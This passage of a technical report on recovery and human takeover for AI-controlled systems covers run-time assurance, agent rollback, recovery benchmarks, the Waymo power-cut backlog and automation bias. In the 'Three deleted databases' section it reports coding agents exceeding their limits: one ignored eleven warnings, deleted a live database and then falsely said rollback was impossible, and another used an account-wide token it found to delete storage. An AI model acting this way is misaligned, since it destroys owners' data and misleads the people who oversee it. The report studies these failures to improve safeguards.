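Suppose a wrong setting gives the reactor only 60% of the cooling it needs. As in the nine-minute recovery above, the operator corrects the setting after 6 minutes, and the cooling then climbs steadily to 100% over the next 3. The area is a rectangle plus a triangle:

40 × 6 + ½ × 40 × 3 = 300 percentage-point minutes

The loss is the same as if the reactor had no cooling for 3 minutes. An alarm that sounded a minute earlier would reduce the loss from 300 to 260, and so would an operator who responded a minute faster. The owner can therefore compare improvements to different parts of the response.

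The assessor has to check the time budget separately, because the area alone cannot show whether the plant met its deadline. Cooling that stays 5% too low for an hour also adds up to 300, but in this example the damage would have begun after 12 minutes.

Q should measure the cooling itself, because a curve of the controller's response times would show no loss during a silent degradation.

### Run-time assurance

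Some systems can intervene without waiting for an operator. In run-time assurance, an AI controls a process only while the process stays within a set boundary. When a monitor detects that the process has reached the boundary, a much simpler controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but they don't have to prove that the AI is always right. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a similar arrangement on the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

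For the reactor, the simple controller could just open the cooling valve fully and stop the flow of ingredients. Choosing the boundary at which it takes over is harder. Suppose a wrong setting heats the reactor by 2°C a minute, and damage begins at 24°C above normal. Extra cooling takes 3 minutes to work, and the temperature rises another 6°C in that time. The simple controller must therefore take over by the time the reactor is 18°C above normal.

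That boundary would be too high if some recipe could heat the reactor twice as fast. The 3-minute delay would then add 12°C, so the simple controller would have to take over by 12°C above normal. If harmless fluctuations reach 3°C, the owner has to choose a boundary between 3°C and 12°C. A low boundary leaves more time but causes more needless switches, each of which might spoil a batch. To check the choice, testers can bring the water-filled reactor to the boundary under the worst conditions they expect and see whether the simple controller returns it to normal.

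With this arrangement, the AI's error rate mostly determines how often the plant switches controllers, and the reliability of the switch determines how often an error does damage. This is a great advantage when nobody can measure the error rate well.

Run-time assurance needs a boundary that an instrument can measure and a simple controller that can keep the process safe once it reaches that boundary. A temperature limit is easy to measure, but loan approvals have no such boundary, because no instrument can show at the time that a particular approval is wrong. The monitor also needs its own sensor, so that one faulty sensor doesn't affect both the monitor and the AI (a common-cause failure). The AI should not regain control until someone knows why it lost control, because otherwise the two controllers might keep replacing each other.

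### Undoing what an agent has done

AI agents that work with software usually recover from a failure by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state. This is called a rollback. The state has several parts, and a rollback may not restore all of them. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that some popular agent frameworks restore the files an agent has edited but not the programs it started, so the programs no longer match the files. For example, a program may still be using settings from a file that the rollback has replaced.

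Effects outside the agent's own workspace are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, distinguishes between restoring the agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect such as a payment or a deletion. Rollback was the rarest capability in the survey, especially for external effects. Rollback requires the system to record, when it acts, what each action changed and which information prompted it. Without that record, someone who discovers that an agent relied on false information cannot tell which of its later decisions need repair.

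A further problem is that an interrupted action may or may not have taken effect. Suppose an agent updates a support ticket, and the connection fails before a reply arrives. Trying again may apply the update twice, but assuming that it worked may leave the ticket unchanged. The standard remedy is to make requests idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. The agent's software gives each action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system can ignore repeats.

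Xu tested whether idempotency is enough. The full system combined idempotency with authorisation checks, a ledger that records each action before and after it happens, and reconciliation, in which the software queries the receiving system after a crash to find out whether the action took effect. Xu then removed parts of the system and injected faults.

- Three simpler systems each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request. The full system never did.
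- Without the ledger and related controls, the system still avoided duplicates, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full system.
- Without reconciliation there were also no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed an action, the software could not establish whether the action had happened.

The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. The slowdown would probably be smaller in a complete agent, because Xu replayed stored model responses and so left out the time a model takes to respond. The full system also did not mark an action as finished without evidence, so 75 of 100 trials in which the software could not save that evidence remained unresolved. The 300 successful recoveries are limited evidence, because Xu reused 42 distinct proposed actions throughout, and an agent in real use would propose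 many others.

Limiting an agent's permissions can be easier than recovering from its actions. Xu's simplest system carried out all 100 unauthorised actions in the test. A version that checked authorisation before acting blocked all 100 and was no slower. A permission check can't stop an agent from making a bad decision within its authority, but it limits how much may need to be undone.

### How well current agents recover

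If an agent cannot do a task under normal conditions, testing it on that task with a fault won't show whether it can recover, so researchers try to measure the two abilities separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's accuracy with injected faults by its accuracy without them, and cap the result at 1. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 with faults scores 0.9. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues (2026) point out that a conditional score like this is undefined for an agent that normally completes no tasks, so they also report how often agents recover overall.

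Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the latest being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026, on customer service and general research tasks. Most scored close to 1, so recovery from tool failures seems nearly solved.

The test was milder than its headline figure implies. The researchers set a 20% chance of a fault on each call to a tool or service. By their published pseudocode, however, the test software then makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees anything, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a fault reaches the agent is

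0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% per call. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter a fault in about 19% of tasks. Even if it failed every one of those tasks, it would keep about 81% of its normal accuracy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent recovers well.

Iannillo and Owotogbe got a very different result with mostly permanent faults. The average quality of the agents' work fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Some tasks may be impossible once a tool has permanently failed, so the drop reflects the faults as well as the agents' ability to recover. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and the larger kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller.

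Gupta separated the faults that an agent could overcome from those that made the task impossible. Recovery was possible in 84 of the 96 runs. The table shows how many of the 96 ended with the correct files and records.

| Model | Automatic recovery only | With a neutral reminder | With information and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 72 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83 | 83 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

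Sol had one run with an unknown outcome in each of the first two columns. Apart from those two runs, both recent models succeeded whenever success was possible, while GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, benefited from help.

Advice does not always help. In a larger experiment with an earlier version of the advice, GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 runs with a neutral reminder and 124 with the advice. In the 20 runs where only the advised agent failed, a temporary limit on requests had interrupted the work. Each of those agents still had six tools available but used none again, and reported that the task was incomplete. This may be because the advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. In another experiment, Sol did worse with advice than with the neutral reminder in 17 comparisons and better in none. An assessor should therefore repeat recovery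 tests whenever someone rewrites an agent's instructions, even if the model stays the same.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that an agent is fit for a particular job. Gupta's tasks were small, and the instructions gave the agent the exact text to write. Even if the 84 successful runs had been independent, they would support only an upper bound of about 1 in 28 on the failure rate for those kinds of faults. Rabanser and colleagues exclude repair time from their measures and list checkpoints and recovery among the open research questions, so a firm with a six-hour impact tolerance would have to do its own measurements of repair time.

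### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr reported that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The app used the same database for development and real data, so only those warnings protected the real records from the agent's experiments.

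The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes, but SaaStr said the agent had no access to the company's documentation. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's report, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

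Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving restoration and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases is the most important change because it limits what the agent can reach. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a ban on changes.

Users still need to know what a rollback covers. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user chooses otherwise, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. Replit's *Data recovery* page states that this procedure can go back 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan. If an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for ten days, a customer with 7 days of history has no clean copy to restore. An organisation therefore needs to keep enough history to cover the time it takes to detect an error.

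Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) gives a timeline of a second deletion, in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Code agent wiped out DataTalks.Club's course platform. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. That file was on an old computer, and without it Terraform began to create duplicates of infrastructure that already existed. Grigorev asked the agent to remove only the duplicates and copied the old file across. The agent loaded the file, which listed the live platform, and ran a command that destroyed everything on the list.

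Grigorev soon noticed that the platform was down, but the same command had deleted both the database and its automatic backups, which made this a common-cause failure. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had not planned for that copy, so the recovery is better evidence of luck than of recoverability.

Grigorev accepts the blame and notes that the agent had advised keeping the new project separate from the existing platform. He had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now runs all such commands himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, an automatic process also builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can answer a simple query. This takes 20 to 30 minutes and shows that the backup can be restored, but it would not reveal that an agent had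 altered half the homework grades. A stronger test would also compare some of the contents with an independent record.

Two months later an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. While working on something else, the agent found an access token valid for the customer's whole account and used it to delete the storage volume. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately and made the backups appear to be gone too. Railway recovered the data after an outage that Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours. It also extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the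 agent had used.

The delay is a good example of a design change that makes recovery possible even if the agent does not recognise its mistake and nobody has predicted why it might delete something. But a drill on the website alone would have given Railway's customers false confidence, so testers need to inject faults through the interface the agent can use.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

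On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

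After a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 of the taxis had stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo apologised, but would not tell the city how many remote operators it had for each car.

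Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 operators can each answer one request a minute, and the cars together normally send 5 requests a minute. In a power cut the cars send 30 a minute. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 30 minutes to reach an operator. If requests then fall back to 5 a minute, the operators need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog. A drill with one car at a time would not reveal this problem, because the delay comes from the number of requests and not from operators working slowly.

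The jam also made recovery harder. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance operators handle each car separately. Stopping is usually safe for one car on a quiet street, but much less safe for hundreds of cars on a route that ambulances need.

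Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests, though it also removes some human checks at junctions where the lights have failed. The company also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

To test changes like these, Waymo would have to simulate a city-wide failure with realistic staffing and cars blocking one another, and measure the longest waits. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads and disrupt the mobile network at the same time, leaving many cars in need of help but unable to contact staff.

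### How many drills the reactor needs

At up to 1.5 wrong settings a year, the plant may fail to correct at most 1 in 150 in time. The 3/n rule works for drills as well as for batches:

3/n = 1/150, so n = 450

If the plant corrects the setting in time in all 450 drills, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 150 wrong settings would not be corrected in time. The drills take seven and a half months at two a day, compared with 300 years for 150,000 faultless batches.

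The calculation slightly overstates the confidence that the plant meets the owner's limit. It combines two bounds that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence may be only 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 680 drills. A single late correction would increase the number needed from 450 to about 710. If the owner changes the alarm after a failed drill, the count may have to start again, as it does when someone retrains the controller.

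A much larger error can come from the choice of faults. Suppose the controller and the alarm read the same temperature sensor, and 5% of real wrong settings happen because that sensor has frozen at a normal reading. The alarm then stays silent and nobody corrects the setting. At 1.5 wrong settings a year, damage from this cause alone would occur at a rate of

1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 a year

or about once every 13 years. The owner's limit is once in 100.

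The plant could still pass all 450 drills if the testers always override the controller's output, because the sensor would then work normally and the alarm would sound every time. Another 10,000 drills of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but one drill with a frozen sensor would. The controller has not yet failed in real use, so nobody knows how common each kind of failure is, and the testers cannot draw their drills at random from real failures. If they could, about 22 of the 450 would involve the sensor.

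The assessor therefore has to look for anything the controller shares with its safeguards. A wiring diagram will show a shared sensor or power supply. Other connections are easier to miss, such as a software update that changes both the controller and the alarm, or a technician who calibrates two sensors with the same faulty instrument. The testers should then disable each shared item.

Giving the alarm its own sensor would fix most of the problem. Suppose the plant could then correct 99 of every 100 wrong settings that a frozen controller sensor causes. Damage from this cause would fall to 0.00075 a year, and 300 faultless drills with that sensor frozen would support the figure. To keep total damage within the owner's limit, the plant could fail to correct at most 1 in 154 of the other wrong settings, which would take another 462 drills to show. Running all 762 drills at two a day would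 take just over a year.

That plan still relies on the 5% estimate. An assessor who cannot estimate the mix of faults could ask for 450 drills of each type without a failure, because a plant that fails to recover from at most 1 in 150 faults of each type will meet the target whatever the mix. For the five types in the table of reactor faults, this comes to 2,250 drills, or about three years' work. Even then, the assessor would have no evidence about a sixth type that nobody thought to inject.

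## Testing whether people can take over

The operator's ability to take over needs its own test. A successful drill shows that the plant as a whole corrected the wrong setting in time, but the operator accounts for 4 of the 9 minutes in a typical recovery, and an operator's performance is more likely than the equipment's to change between drills. An operator who diagnosed the fault last month may now be tired, out of practice or convinced that the controller is always right.

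### Takeover risk as a criterion for automation

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that the key test of whether a nuclear plant can use AI for high-level automation is whether control can pass between the AI and a person, in either direction, with acceptable risk. Small modular reactors are compact nuclear reactors that rely heavily on passive safety features. The paper distinguishes five levels of automation.

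| Level | Who controls the process | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | The person | Monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Decision support | The person | Decides with the help of alarms and displays |
| 3. Shared control | Both | Can override the machine, and steps in when set conditions arise |
| 4. Supervisory control | The machine | Watches constantly, and intervenes in an emergency or when the machine asks |
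| 5. Autonomous control | The machine | Makes only strategic decisions, such as when to do maintenance |

Takeovers matter at levels 3 and 4, because at the other levels control stays with either the person or the machine. The chemical reactor's AI controller is at level 4. Mascherona and colleagues rule out level 5 for nuclear plants.

Their example of a bad takeover involved no AI. In 2010, operators at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American power station, did not fully switch a control rod, which regulates the nuclear reaction, from automatic to manual operation. The power rose within about 40 seconds, and both it and the coolant pressure became too high. The chemical reactor's operators have 12 minutes, but they could make the same mistake by changing the cooling setting without switching off the controller, which might then change it back.

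### Finding unsafe takeovers with STPA

To find out how a takeover can go wrong, Mascherona and colleagues use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which works in five steps.

1. The analysts name the hazard. Here it is a transfer of responsibility between person and machine that goes wrong and leaves a dangerous process out of control, even temporarily.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller receives.
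3. They list the control actions. For a takeover, these include watching for trouble, asking the other party to take control, taking control and giving it back.
4. They consider how each action could be unsafe. Someone might omit it, do it when it is dangerous, do it too early or too late, or stop before it is complete.
5. They look for causes, such as a failed sensor, gaps in the AI's training data, a confusing display or an operator who trusts the AI too much or too little.

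The table gives some of the unsafe actions that they found, with examples from the chemical reactor.

| Action | How it becomes unsafe | Example at the chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Person watches for trouble | Keeps watching when it is time to act | The operator sees the temperature climb and waits for one more reading |
| Machine requests a takeover | Asks too late | The controller asks for help only when the cooling valve is already fully open |
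| Person takes over | Does not understand the current state | The operator does not know how much of the mixture has yet to react |
| Person hands control back | Does so while the fault is still present | The operator restarts the AI before anyone has replaced a faulty sensor |
| Machine takes over from the person | Acts too late or not at all | The operator has collapsed, and nothing corrects the cooling |

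Each row can be turned into a drill. An assessor who only overrides the controller's output and times the response would test at most the third row and would not learn what happens when the operator hands control back.

The list comes from reasoning about generic plants, and Mascherona and colleagues have not yet applied it to a real one. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure of finding every cause, so they also want safety margins and several layers of defence. They would first apply the British legal test for reducing nuclear risk, then add a probabilistic analysis if a regulator wants a number.

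Acceptable takeover risk also can't be the only criterion, and they acknowledge that there may be others. Even a plant whose operators handle takeovers well might struggle if the controller needed one every day.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when an event-based assessment relies on people taking over and nobody has realistically tested whether they can. The aircraft's MCAS system automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional software, but Boeing, like the reactor's owner, had to judge whether people would correct an automatic system that acted wrongly.

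According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by American accident investigators, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS command and act immediately to counter it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed this assumption. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

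In a report quoted by CBS News, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that the four-second figure was one reason for the "major" rating, and that Boeing did not tell the FAA about the early simulator trials.

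The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing's assessment did not rate the hazard as severe enough to require a backup such as a second sensor, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had only assumed that pilots would recover, but that assumption removed the need for a safeguard that would have made the failure rarer. In 2016 Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The NTSB notes that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that Boeing left the rating unchanged.

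The simulator tests were also easier than a real failure. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might have caused the movement. In flight, three crews faced that movement along with a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude, all set off by a faulty sensor.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
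| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several nose-down commands, noticed the pattern and cut off the electric trim | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 commands in 6 minutes, but not fully the last few | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently cut off the electric trim after two commands, but it seems to have been on again shortly before the crash | Crashed, killing 157 |

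The Ethiopian crew discussed the right switches and apparently used them, so they might have passed a test of whether they knew the procedure. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down at that point, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. An assessor needs to check both that the person chooses the right response and that the takeover returns the system to an acceptable state.

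The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. These changes would improve event-based assessment without replacing it. Bye, a researcher at the Halden nuclear safety project, similarly expects in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that existing methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how people might fail at a task, will work for AI systems. He argues that most modern methods start from the person's role, which matters more than the technology. He wants designers to settle that role at the beginning and test it in simulation. Assessors need measured response times whichever method they use.

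### The Resilience Stress Test

A takeover drill usually starts with an alarm, but an AI that gives advice can get worse without one, so its users have to notice for themselves. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes the Resilience Stress Test to measure how well people cope, and tries it on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total.

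The test applies the idea of a resilience curve to a person. Let q₀ be someone's performance before the AI gets worse, and q(t) their performance at time t afterwards. Their relative performance is

p(t) = q(t) / q₀

The deepest loss, D, is 1 minus the lowest value of p(t). The average loss over an observation period of length T is

L = (1/T) ∫ max(1 − p(t), 0) dt

and functional resilience, FR, is 1 − L. A person who never drops below their starting level scores 1. The average loss distinguishes a brief lapse from a long one, which D cannot do.

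The best evidence comes from a chess study with 100 participants. Each person chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the AI's quality fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. The share of that group's final choices that were advantageous moves fell sharply and then partly recovered.

| Trials | Performance | Relative to trials 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
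| 11–20, good AI | 0.696 | 1 |
| 21–25, bad AI | 0.208 | 0.299 |
| 26–30, bad AI | 0.328 | 0.471 |

The deepest loss was therefore about 0.70, and

FR = 1 − (0.701 + 0.529) / 2 = 0.385

The moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not change comparably, so the drop came from how they used the advice. They scored 0.208, close to what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion from an AI that was right 20% of the time. Only four of the 48 people in this group with a high enough starting score to analyse individually (8.3%) regained at least 90% of their starting score by the last five trials.

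In each of two other studies, participants made 24 judgements, and the AI gave misleading advice on five. One study asked non-experts about art, and the other asked professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology about skin conditions. Liu compares the share of correct answers before the misleading advice (B⁻) with the share afterwards (CP⁻), and calls the difference Δ⁻.

| | Art | Dermatology |
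|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Correct before misleading advice (B⁻) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Correct after misleading advice (CP⁻) | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change in percentage points (Δ⁻) | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Corrected a mistake when the AI was right | 30.6% | 10.0% |

Bad advice hurt the professionals less, but they also made much less use of good advice. Liu cautions against reading much into the comparison because the tasks and people differed. Within the art study, however, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.419, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). The link was weaker in dermatology. Someone who ignored the AI completely would look very resilient on a test with only bad advice.

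Whether it helps to make operators more sceptical depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that with display A, operators make the right decision 95% of the time when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong. With display B, which encourages them to doubt the AI, the figures are 88% and 85%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, operators are right about 93% of the time with A and 88% with B. B is better only if the AI is wrong more than about 22% of the time, or if accepting a bad setting does far more harm than rejecting a good one. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the AI's error rate even to choose a display.

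The fourth study shows why the test needs a baseline. The study asked 258 people to plan trips of varying complexity. They did worse on the more complex trips even before they saw misleading advice, and the advice lowered their accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Without the baseline, their poorer results with the advice on complex trips might look like a lack of resilience. Better training in the task itself would probably help these people more than a warning about the AI.

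In the fifth study, 249 people solved logic problems, and some received a tutorial about how well they were doing. Among those who had misjudged their own performance, the average error in their estimate fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial had almost no effect on how often people were right when the AI was wrong (a change of −1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0). Training a plant's operators to judge their own abilities more accurately may therefore not help them catch more of the controller's errors.

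Liu reanalysed existing data and had looked at it while developing the method, so the results do not independently confirm that the test works. The tasks were also short. The chess players had only ten trials to adapt, and the art and dermatology participants each saw only five misleading suggestions, too few to rank individuals reliably. None of the participants was running a chemical plant at night, so the size of the chess result should not be assumed to hold in a control room. The same test design can still be used there, with the plant's own staff and tasks.

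### Automation bias and lost skill

People who have the skill to catch an AI's errors can still miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. An operator at the reactor who ignores a rising temperature because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission.

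Stein's review of the evidence includes studies in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. In another study, deliberately inaccurate readings of heart traces reduced trainee doctors' accuracy from 57% to 48%. Explanations helped little in a study of diagnosis, where biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

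Two of the findings affect how an assessor should test operators. In one research programme, pilots had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but they did so in a simulator, so interviews are a poor substitute for drills. In another experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had not flagged. If each of two operators misses 1 error in 10, an event tree that treats them as independent gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 100, but the true rate could be close to 1 in 10 if both are waiting for the same alarm.

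A person who knows the AI is off may still have lost the skill to do the job well. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety, argues that supervisors lose practice at spotting hazards once a camera does it for them. This is plausible, but the article offers no data.

The most-discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95%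 confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in procedures to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and accept that this may have affected the result. They add that detection rates fell most at centres where they had been unusually high, and might have drifted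 back towards the average anyway.

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if busier schedules or different patients had lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure hardly changed.

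A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
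|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Less experienced doctors may have been improving with practice anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. Several of them also did few procedures in the last phase. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better later performance among those who had trained with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

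Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The reactor operator's situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors, because an operator who has to take over will have been relying on the controller until that moment. But the Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, whereas an operator may have to discover that the controller is wrong.

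The evidence that AI erodes skill is therefore weak so far, but assuming that skills last would be unwise. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period in which they only monitor. At the reactor, such periods would be very long. If the plant has five shift crews and the controller makes 1.5 wrong settings a year, each crew would face a real error about once every three years. With a new controller that made a tenth as many errors, the interval would be about 33 years.

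A better controller could make the plant more dangerous. If the current controller makes 1.5 wrong settings a year and the crews correct 1 in 150 of them too late, damaging overheating happens 0.01 times a year, which is the owner's limit. If the new controller makes 0.15 wrong settings a year, but the crews are so out of practice that they correct 1 in 10 too late, the rate rises to 0.015. The probability of recovery may depend on how often failures happen, so the assessor cannot reuse an old figure for it after the controller improves.

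### A takeover drill for the reactor

The plant can run takeover drills on a simulator or on the reactor filled with water.

1. **Use ordinary crews under ordinary conditions.** The drill should be unannounced, include night shifts and come after several hours of routine monitoring. A crew that exists only on paper fails at this step, like the unstaffed contact centre in finance.
2. **Measure a baseline.** Each crew first runs comparable batches by hand. If it is slow without the AI too, it needs training in the task itself.
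3. **Make the AI worse in several ways.** It might stop, suddenly choose a wrong setting or deteriorate over a series of batches. Every alarm that the underlying fault would cause should sound as well.
4. **Include batches in which the AI is right.** Some of its correct settings should look odd, and the tester counts needless takeovers.
5. **Time each part of the takeover.** Besides detection and recovery, which any fault-injection test should time, the tester records when the crew gains control and when it chooses a correct setting.
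6. **Continue until the AI is back in control.** The crew has to confirm that it has fixed the fault before it hands control back.
7. **Repeat the drill after a gap.** The plant should test the same crews again after months of normal work, and after any change to the controller, the displays or the staffing.

Stein reports that in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do, though it does not eliminate it. The drills therefore also serve as training. Bye suggests a more radical version, which he calls a "wild idea": an AI adviser would randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. On a simulator, this is close to the fourth step, but on a live reactor it would introduce the kind of errors that the plant's staff are trying to catch.

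Suppose a crew took 4 minutes to diagnose and correct a wrong setting when the plant introduced the controller, but takes 8 minutes a year later. The alarm still takes 2 minutes and the cooling still takes 3:

2 + 8 + 3 = 13 minutes

A typical recovery now takes 13 minutes, which exceeds the 12-minute budget, although all the equipment works as well as before. An assessor relying on the original drills would still expect 9 minutes.

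A much smaller slowdown could also break the owner's limit. The operator has 7 minutes to respond. If response times follow a bell curve with an average of 4 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.2, the operator is late about 1 time in 160, which just meets the limit. If the average rises to 5 minutes, the operator is late about 1 time in 21. At 1.5 wrong settings a year, late responses would then lead to damage about once every 14 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting this one-minute slowdown, the assessor would need about 24 drills before it and 24 after. Real response times often include a few very slow ones, so the actual risk may be higher.

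Stopping the flow of ingredients can also give a slow crew more time. Stopping it 4 minutes after the error, as in the earlier containment example, would delay the damage until 20 minutes after the error, so a 13-minute recovery would succeed. Operators should therefore practise stopping the flow first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. They have to be willing to do this before they are sure that anything is wrong, even though it may spoil some good batches.

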